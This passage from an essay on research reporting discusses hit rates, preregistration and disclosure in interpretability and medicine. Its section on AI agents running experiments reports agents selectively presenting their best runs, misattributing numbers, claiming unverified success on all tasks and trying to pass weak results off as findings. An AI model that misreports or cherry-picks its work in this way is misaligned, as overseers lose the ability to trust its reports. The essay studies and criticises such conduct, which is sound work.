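- Every change of layer, component, strength, prompts or measure adds a variant.
- A pilot counts as an attempt if the team would have reported its result as a finding had it worked. Otherwise it is search effort.
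- A bug removes a run only if the team found it with a check that it would also have applied to a success. The run stays on the list with the reason for its exclusion.
- If the model cannot do the task when someone simply asks it to, the hypothesis is untested. It is neither a hit nor a miss.

The condition about bugs is the easiest to break without noticing. Researchers are more likely to search their code for mistakes after a disappointing result than after a good one, so the bugs they find will mostly be in failed runs.

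### A ledger for an invented project

Suppose a team wants to know how a 48-layer model chooses between formal and casual language. It writes down each prediction before testing it and keeps the following ledger:

| Prediction | Variants | Variants that worked | Hours | Exclusions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a formality vector at layer 20 makes replies formal | 1 | 0 | 3 | None | Miss |
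| The same vector works at one or more of the other 47 layers | 47 | 3 | 6 | None | Hit |
| Ablating one of ten chosen attention heads makes replies casual | 10 | 0 | 8 | Two runs used the wrong heads; the team fixed the code and repeated them | Miss |
| Patching in the greeting from a formal letter makes the reply formal | 4 | 1 | 5 | None | Hit |
| The vector makes replies in French formal | 3 | 0 | 4 | All three, because the model could not write formal French when asked | Untested |
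| Subtracting the vector makes replies to formal letters casual | 2 | 0 | 6 | None | Miss |
| Pilot: which of five measures of formality agrees best with human readers? | 5 | Not applicable | 4 | None | Search effort |

The team's hit rate is 40% (two of five valid tests) if we count hypotheses, but about 6% (4 of 64) if we count variants. Someone who regards the first two rows as a single idea about the vector would say two of four hypotheses, and someone who thinks the team should have checked the model's French beforehand might count that row as a miss and say two of six.

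These choices can reverse the conclusion. Of the two researchers described earlier, the one who understands the model hits 60% of the time and the one who guesses hits 5% of the time. Two hits and three misses favour understanding by about 11 to 1. Four hits and 60 misses, treated as independent attempts, favour guessing by more than a billion billion to one.

Both figures are wrong. The 11 to 1 figure treats finding a good layer among 47 as no easier than picking it first time. The other treats neighbouring layers as unrelated and counts 44 of them as failed predictions, although the team never predicted they would work. The count of hypotheses is still the better guide to how well the team understands the model, as long as the paper mentions that one of the two hits came from a sweep of 47 layers. Readers who only want to know whether the vector works at its best layer need a test on new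 prompts, not either count.

The ledger would take up about half a page of an appendix and would record 36 hours of work. Readers who disagree with an exclusion, or with how the team divided its ideas into hypotheses, could use it to recalculate the rate. They could not do that if the paper reported only that 40% of the team's predictions had succeeded.

### When AI agents run the experiments

AI agents now design and run some experiments, and software can save every command they issue. Keeping a ledger therefore takes much less work, and nobody has to reconstruct the attempts from memory. But even with a complete log, someone has to decide what to count. OmniScientist, a system that turns raw scientific data into finished papers, ran code an average of 31.8 times per study in its experiment stage. Across 36 studies, in fields from seismology to pathology, it made about 1,145 executions,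 which produced 332 analyses. Many of the executions were presumably repairs to code that had crashed.

A paper may also leave out the failures. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the instructions given to the agent, which must list any failed or weak analysis as "demoted", even if that analysis was the main test of its hypothesis, and "the paper does not mention it". The agent demoted 67 of the 332 analyses, or about a fifth.

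The software enforces this. It blocked the agent from finishing 51 times, across 26 of the 36 studies, because the paper still contained a non-significant analysis. Li and colleagues describe these cases as attempts to present weak results as findings, and stopping such attempts was reasonable. But the rule also prevented the agent from keeping a secondary analysis in the paper and saying plainly that it had found nothing.

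The system's safeguards offer some protection against lucky findings. When the agent corrects for the number of tests, it must include the demoted ones, so hiding a failure cannot make the remaining p-values look better. The agent may also conclude that its hypothesis was wrong. It did so in two studies and reported mixed results in another 17. These safeguards help much less with a claim of understanding, because a reader might learn that the agent ran nine tests without learning which two ideas failed. The log still contains that information, but a reader would need access to the log and time to read it.

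Few audits have examined selective reporting by agents, and their results conflict. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes Owen's case study InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Owen removed the selection that went beyond the task's rules.

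*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found the opposite in two other projects. The researchers reviewed the agents' raw exchanges with the language model and all the code they had committed, and found no sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments. They were surprised that the agents gave up their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Two projects are too few to show how agents usually behave, but they show that agents don't always hide their failures.

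Selection can also happen before any experiment has failed. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two earlier systems by asking them to choose four datasets from a list of twenty, which had meaningless names and fell into five levels of difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 made 18% of its choices from the easiest level when it could not see the best known scores, and 47% when it could. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list about 80% of the time, whatever order they were in, which is a poor way to choose but does not favour good results.

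Readers would struggle to detect such problems from the papers alone. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a study by Luo and colleagues asked auditors to spot hidden flaws in research by AI systems. Working from the manuscript, they were right 53.7% of the time on a balanced set of cases, little better than chance. With the logs and other files from the research, they were right 81.5% of the time.

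However, agents do not always provide the necessary records. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems and were told to supply records including a timestamped plan, a training log for each run and a list of attempted work. Some of the required records were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. Having the software that runs the agent keep the log is therefore safer than relying on the agent to write one.

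Even a full log is hard to use if nobody can tell which run produced which number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of those submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agents' files, but for a different experiment, measure or run from the one reported in the paper. Checking only that a number appears somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. The ledger therefore needs to link each reported result to a particular run.

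Someone other than the agent should also decide what counts as a hit. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) mentions an agent that reported success on all eight of its tasks, though checks could verify none of them. Its own labels would have given a hit rate of 100%.

The largest gap in reporting may be whole studies that go unpublished, rather than attempts left out of published ones. A complete OmniScientist run cost between $0.03 and $4.34, so somebody could run a thousand for at most $4,340 and publish the best few. The log for each published paper could be complete and accurate without mentioning any of the other runs. To count those runs, readers would need a log of the whole project, including the unpublished studies.

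## Whether disclosure rules change what researchers publish

No scientific field seems to require authors to report a hit rate, so there is no direct evidence of what such a rule would do. But medicine and psychology have tried to make researchers disclose disappointing results, mostly by asking them to register their studies in advance, and several teams have measured the effects.

### Results that nobody writes up

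Unpublished failures are hard to study because outsiders usually don't know they exist. But the American programme Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, which runs survey experiments for researchers on representative samples of adults, keeps a public archive of the experiments. Reviewers assess each proposal beforehand, so even the unpublished experiments had passed review. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced what became of 221 of these experiments from 2002 to 2012.

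Journals published about 60% of the studies with strong results, but only 20% of those with null results, in which most or all of the hypotheses had failed. Most of this difference arose because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, although they wrote up nearly all the strong ones. Among the studies they did write up, the result made no significant difference to the chance of publication. The figures imply that journals published about 57% of the written-up null results and 63% of the strong ones.

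Journals may still be partly to blame. Of 26 researchers who explained by email why they had not written up a null result, 15 thought it had no chance of publication, and nine had prioritized other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples that were easier to obtain. Unless those papers mentioned the earlier experiment, their readers would not have known that a better study had found a null result.

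This comparison is observational, so the studies with null results may have differed from the others in other ways. But the pattern remained when Franco and colleagues controlled for the researchers' publication records, their disciplines and the date of the study.

If interpretability researchers behave similarly, a rule that applies when they submit a paper will not cover the projects they abandon. It could still cover the failed attempts behind a successful finding, which may be easier to disclose because the researchers already have a paper worth publishing and only need to add a few sentences.

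### Fewer successes after registration

The largest reported difference is in psychology. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist, and in each of 152 ordinary papers. The evidence supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

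A simple formula shows how odd the second figure is:

share of positive results = t × power + (1 − t) × false-positive rate

Here t is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and power is the probability that a study detects an effect that exists. Almudevar and Almudevar (2026), in *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology*, take 90% as a typical power and 5% as a typical false-positive rate. With those values, 47.5% of results would be positive if half of all tested hypotheses were true, and 90% would be positive if all of them were. So even if psychologists tested only true hypotheses and reported every result honestly, they would not reach 96% unless their studies had more than 90% power. The formula gives about 44%, the rate in registered reports, when 46% of the hypotheses are true.

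The format may not account for the whole gap. Researchers choose whether to submit a registered report, and they may do so to test ideas they already doubt or to replicate other people's doubtful findings. Scheel and colleagues call a reduction in selective publication and false positives a plausible factor, and their comparison cannot establish more than that. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) set out to build a detailed database of registered reports and closely matched standard articles, because there was relatively little evidence on whether the format works as intended.

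A well-known medical comparison has a similar weakness. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

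None of the earlier trials was registered before publication and all the later ones were, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow causal conclusions. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed, so they could rule out the explanation that later trials compared new drugs with effective older ones instead of placebos. They could not rule out improvements in ordinary heart care, which would make it harder for any new treatment to add much. The institute had also become more closely involved in designing and running the trials.

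The later trials also set themselves harder targets. The outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list can be roughly divided into bodily measurements, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, and actual illness or death:

| Main outcome | Benefit found, before 2000 | Benefit found, 2000 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily measurement | 10 of 16 trials | 1 of 4 trials |
| Illness or death | 7 of 14 trials | 1 of 21 trials |

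The change of targets explains little of the decline, since successes fell steeply even among trials that measured illness or death. But 8% is so low that the end of selective reporting is probably not the only cause. Almudevar and Almudevar cite a review in which new treatments did better than standard ones in about 50–60% of randomised trials.

The best evidence that registration contributed is that 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If researchers could have chosen their main outcome afterwards, almost half of the trials might have reported a success, which is not far from the earlier 57%. Seven of the 30 earlier papers had not named a main outcome. An interpretability team that records five measures of honesty has the same freedom until it commits to one.

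### Registered studies with just as many successes

Other comparisons have found smaller effects or none. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* covers 425 medical trials whose main results could be classed as favourable or unfavourable. The results were favourable in 89% of the 35 unregistered trials and 64% of the 390 registered ones. Something other than registration probably explains part of this gap, because it appeared regardless of when the researchers had registered. Registering a plan after the main results have started to come in cannot prevent anyone from choosing an outcome to suit them. Careful researchers may also be more likely to register.

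*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the new drug at least as often as unregistered ones, even after allowing for sample size, blinding and industry sponsorship. One suggested explanation is that sponsors registered their most promising trials early.

In psychology, a team matched 193 studies that had earned a preregistration prize or badge with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. On average, 69% of the results in the preregistered studies were positive, compared with 68% in the others. Average effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference was not statistically significant. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116, and were more than twice as likely to include a calculation of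 the sample size needed.

These figures cannot be compared directly with the 44% for registered reports, because that study counted only each paper's first hypothesis, while the matched comparison counted many results per paper. Still, registered reports have an obvious advantage because their authors are already promised publication. Authors who only file a plan must still persuade an editor afterwards, and those whose studies fail may never submit. A rule that makes interpretability researchers record their attempts but lets reviewers reject papers with many failures would be more like filing a plan without a promise of publication.

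### A paper about rigour that misreported its own plan

Registration also does little good if nobody compares the plan with the paper. In November 2023, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues reported in *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable* that 16 new findings had replicated at a rate of 86%. They attributed this to preregistration, large samples and openness about methods, and concluded that the result justified confidence in such practices. That rate would have been an impressive improvement on the 55% found in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which describes attempts to replicate 274 claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018.

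The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The retraction notice, which Jessica (2024) quotes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, gives several reasons. The paper had misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test and had reported its data and analyses incompletely. It also said that the measures and analyses behind its main claim were preregistered, when they were not. The authors had chosen some of those measures and analyses with knowledge of the data.

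According to Bak-Coleman and Devezer, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, the project was originally meant to test whether merely investigating an effect can make it shrink in later studies. The preregistered analyses found no support for this idea. The project's researchers moved most of those null results to the supplement and focused the published article on replicability instead.

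Jessica, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, found another problem that applies to any hit rate. The paper sometimes counted the effects from early pilot studies as its "original discoveries" and sometimes counted those from the later confirmatory studies. It said the pilots were preregistered too, but she could find plans for only a handful of them. Two reviewers had complained before publication that details of the pilots were missing.

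Critics could discover all this because the project's plans and files were public, but it took them considerable work, and the investigation that followed lasted more than seven months. The paper had 17 authors, including the head of an organisation that promotes preregistration. Replying to Jessica, the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out that a great many published papers have similar faults and that retractions are too rare and laborious to deal with them. The case shows that readers shouldn't treat the word "preregistered" as evidence until somebody has checked. The study was poorly suited to testing whether rigorous methods improve replication, so its failings aren't evidence that they don't.

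### What machine learning has tried

Machine-learning researchers have borrowed some of these practices without making them compulsory. Bell and Kampman mention that by 2021 major conferences had held several workshops that accepted only preregistered work. By then, conferences had also introduced checklists that ask authors about reproducibility. Bell and Kampman welcome the checklists but complain that they are never binding. They also acknowledge a debate about whether preregistration suits computational research, because researchers often can't predict which settings will work. As one possible compromise, they suggest registering the method of searching for good settings instead of the settings themselves.

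Small rewards may encourage disclosure. When one psychology journal began printing a badge on papers with public data, the proportion of its papers that shared data rose from 3% to 39%. No comparable figure exists for reporting failed attempts, and researchers risk less by sharing data, because a dataset does not usually make them look as though they were guessing.

Some venues also publish negative results, including the *Journal of Interesting Negative Results*. Lan and colleagues doubt that such journals are enough, because researchers share much of what they learn about the weaknesses of published work in forum posts, social-media threads and private messages, where it is easily lost.

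A dispute in 2025 showed that even a standard public test can hide how many attempts came before a published score. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, let companies test unreleased models privately. Critics complained that some companies could test many versions and publish only the best-scoring one. The operators defended private testing as a way for developers to find out which version people preferred.

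Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will, on average, overstate that version's quality by about 15 points. This puts a rival that tested only one version at a disadvantage, and the company learns little about which version to choose. Readers could allow for the inflation if the company stated how many versions it tested. Scoring the chosen version on a new round of votes would make that correction unnecessary.

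### What the proposals of 2026 would disclose

Several papers published in 2026 propose that authors disclose more, but they disagree about what readers are missing. Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, focus on the reasoning that connects an experiment to its conclusion. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold before a result can support a causal claim. For example, researchers who use activation patching have to assume that the patch doesn't work through a route the model normally leaves unused. That assumption failed in the toy network with the misleading direction.

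Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, how they support it. The main text would list each assumption and the evidence for it. Authors would test each core assumption, show how much their conclusions depend on it, or state what finding would count against it. They would also discuss how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

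None of the ten interpretability papers that Lin and Liu examined had a section of this kind. They report the same for a further 30 papers, but that is much weaker evidence because the people classifying them saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Two people using the same instructions agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions, partly because they differed over whether an informal remark about limitations should count. Reviewers enforcing the rule would face the same difficulty. Lin and Liu expect some authors to respond with boilerplate, so they offer templates for particular methods and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones.

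A team could follow all of these rules and still leave 29 failed steering vectors out of its paper. But if it had stated in advance what findings would count against its assumptions, readers could more easily tell which of its attempts had failed.

Lan and colleagues propose continuous reviewing, in which criticism of a paper continues after publication. Researchers would post negative results, replications and objections on a shared platform, and the practices that proved useful there would gradually become guidelines. The system would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that readers could see what else was in doubt when one of them failed. The guidelines would set only minimum requirements and leave everything else to researchers. Lan and colleagues also don't want anyone to treat the guidelines as the definitive test of a study's quality, because passing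 a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The platform would need many active contributors to be useful, and nobody could use it to calculate a hit rate, because it would include only the failed attempts that people chose to post.

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes evaluating interpretability research by running its code rather than relying on the paper alone. This should expose results that the code does not produce, but it would reveal abandoned ideas only if the researchers had left them in the files.

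The proposal that comes closest to asking researchers for a record of their search is in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), which discusses studies that use language models as participants, for instance in economic games. These studies examine behaviour rather than internal mechanisms, but researchers can similarly try one setting after another at almost no cost.

To show how much this freedom matters, Vaccaro tested whether language models are subject to anchoring, in which people's numerical estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models with different system prompts, questions, ways of presenting the number and rules for excluding outliers. An index of the effect is zero when there is no anchoring and typically between 0.3 and 0.6 in people. It ranged from below zero to above one across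 the versions. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies, found human-like anchoring in each, and presented this as evidence that the result was robust.

Under Vaccaro's template, researchers state the exact models, settings and prompts before the experiment begins. They also report the pilot history, including how many prompt versions they tried, which models they tested and whether early results influenced the hypotheses. If they plan to check the finding on several models, they must list them all in advance and report every result. They may change the design in response to pilot results only by rules they have already written down.

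| Proposal | What authors would disclose | Whether readers would learn how many attempts failed |
|---|---|---|
| Identification assumptions | The conditions behind each causal claim and what would count against them | No |
| Continuous reviewing | Negative results, replications and criticism, added at any time | Only some failures, with no total |
| Running the code | Materials that others can execute | Only if the files include the failed runs |
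| Preregistration with pilot history | The full plan, and the prompts and models tried beforehand | Yes for registered tests; for pilots, mainly how much was tried |

The pilot history mostly measures search effort. Readers would learn from it that a team had tried fifteen prompts, but not necessarily how many separate ideas had failed. An interpretability version would also need a line for hypotheses, like the one in the ledger for the formality project.

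Vaccaro also argues that publishing code is not enough. Open code lets others repeat the final experiment, but it usually doesn't show the versions the authors tried before it. Reviewers could search for alternatives themselves, but they have little time and would have to pay for the computing. The authors already know what they tried, so writing it down would take them much less time and money.

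### Making a hit rate look better

Once reviewers care about hit rates, researchers have a reason to raise them, even in ways that teach them nothing. The simplest way is to add easy attempts. Suppose a team makes 10 difficult predictions and two come true. It then adds 20 easy ones, such as predicting that removing an unimportant attention head will change nothing, and all 20 come true. Its hit rate rises from 20% to 73%.

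Comparing the team with an outsider who has never looked inside the model largely defeats this trick. Say that the outsider gets one of the ten difficult predictions right and all 20 of the easy ones:

improvement on the ten difficult predictions = (2 − 1) / (10 − 1) ≈ 0.11

improvement on all thirty = (22 − 21) / (30 − 21) ≈ 0.11

Predictions that the team and the outsider both get right add equally to each count, so they cancel out. A team can still make its understanding look better than it is by picking an unusually ignorant outsider, so it is better for someone else to choose.

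It is harder to prevent researchers from avoiding risky ideas, because readers cannot see an experiment that nobody ran. If conferences preferred papers with high hit rates, a sensible student would test ideas with an 80% chance of success and skip an important one with a 10% chance. Conferences would penalize long shots less if they scored the probabilities researchers stated in advance instead of the number of hits, or if they accepted papers before the results existed. The most direct safeguard is for venues to require papers to report the number of attempts but not rank them by it.

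To deter teams from exploring privately and then registering only what worked, Vaccaro relies on the pilot history, a signed statement that data collection has not begun, and an archive of the models' raw outputs. Dishonest researchers could still lie, but they would have to make a specific false statement, whereas now they can just say nothing. The retraction of Protzko and colleagues' paper shows that other people sometimes check such statements.

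### The price of candour

Honest researchers worry instead that reviewers will punish them for admitting failures. *Registered Reports*, an article introducing the format to psychologists, says that scientific culture gives researchers little incentive to report negative results. The emails that Franco and colleagues collected suggest that many researchers believe this and so don't report them.

The matched comparison of psychology papers is somewhat reassuring. Preregistered papers spent about as long under review as the others (258 days against 269), appeared in more highly cited journals, and received slightly more citations. But the comparison includes only published papers, so it excludes studies that reviewers rejected. Authors can also advertise preregistration as a mark of quality, and they may not be able to do the same with a list of failures.

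Voluntary disclosure is particularly unattractive when few others do it. Two equally good teams might each test five ideas and find support for two. If one reports two hits in five attempts and the other reports only its two hits, the second will look better unless reviewers think to ask what it left out. The first team would not be at this disadvantage if every paper had to give the number of attempts. This is a good argument for asking everyone, for instance with a question on the submission form. Vaccaro similarly wants reviewers to ask how many configurations the authors tested. The form should accept "about thirty" or "we did not keep count" as an answer, because demanding exact figures would encourage people to invent them.

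Reviewers might also react to longer lists of failures by demanding much stronger evidence for the remaining hits, which would make researchers miss more true results. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which ten are true. With 90% power and a significance threshold of .05, they can expect to find nine of the true ideas and accept four or five false ones. If reviewers insist on a threshold of .001 and the experiments stay the same size, power falls to about 48%. The researchers then accept almost no false ideas, but they find only about five of the true ones. Almudevar and Almudevar argue for carefully balancing the two kinds of error instead of focusing only on false positives. In early interpretability research, where another team can often repeat an experiment with few resources, a doubtful hit may be worth publishing as long as readers know how many attempts it took.

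None of these measures would affect projects that never become papers. Franco and colleagues suggest creating prestigious outlets for null results, and think funders could penalize researchers who don't write up the studies they were paid to do. A funder of interpretability research could ask for something much shorter than a paper, such as the half-page ledger, at the end of every project, even those that found nothing.
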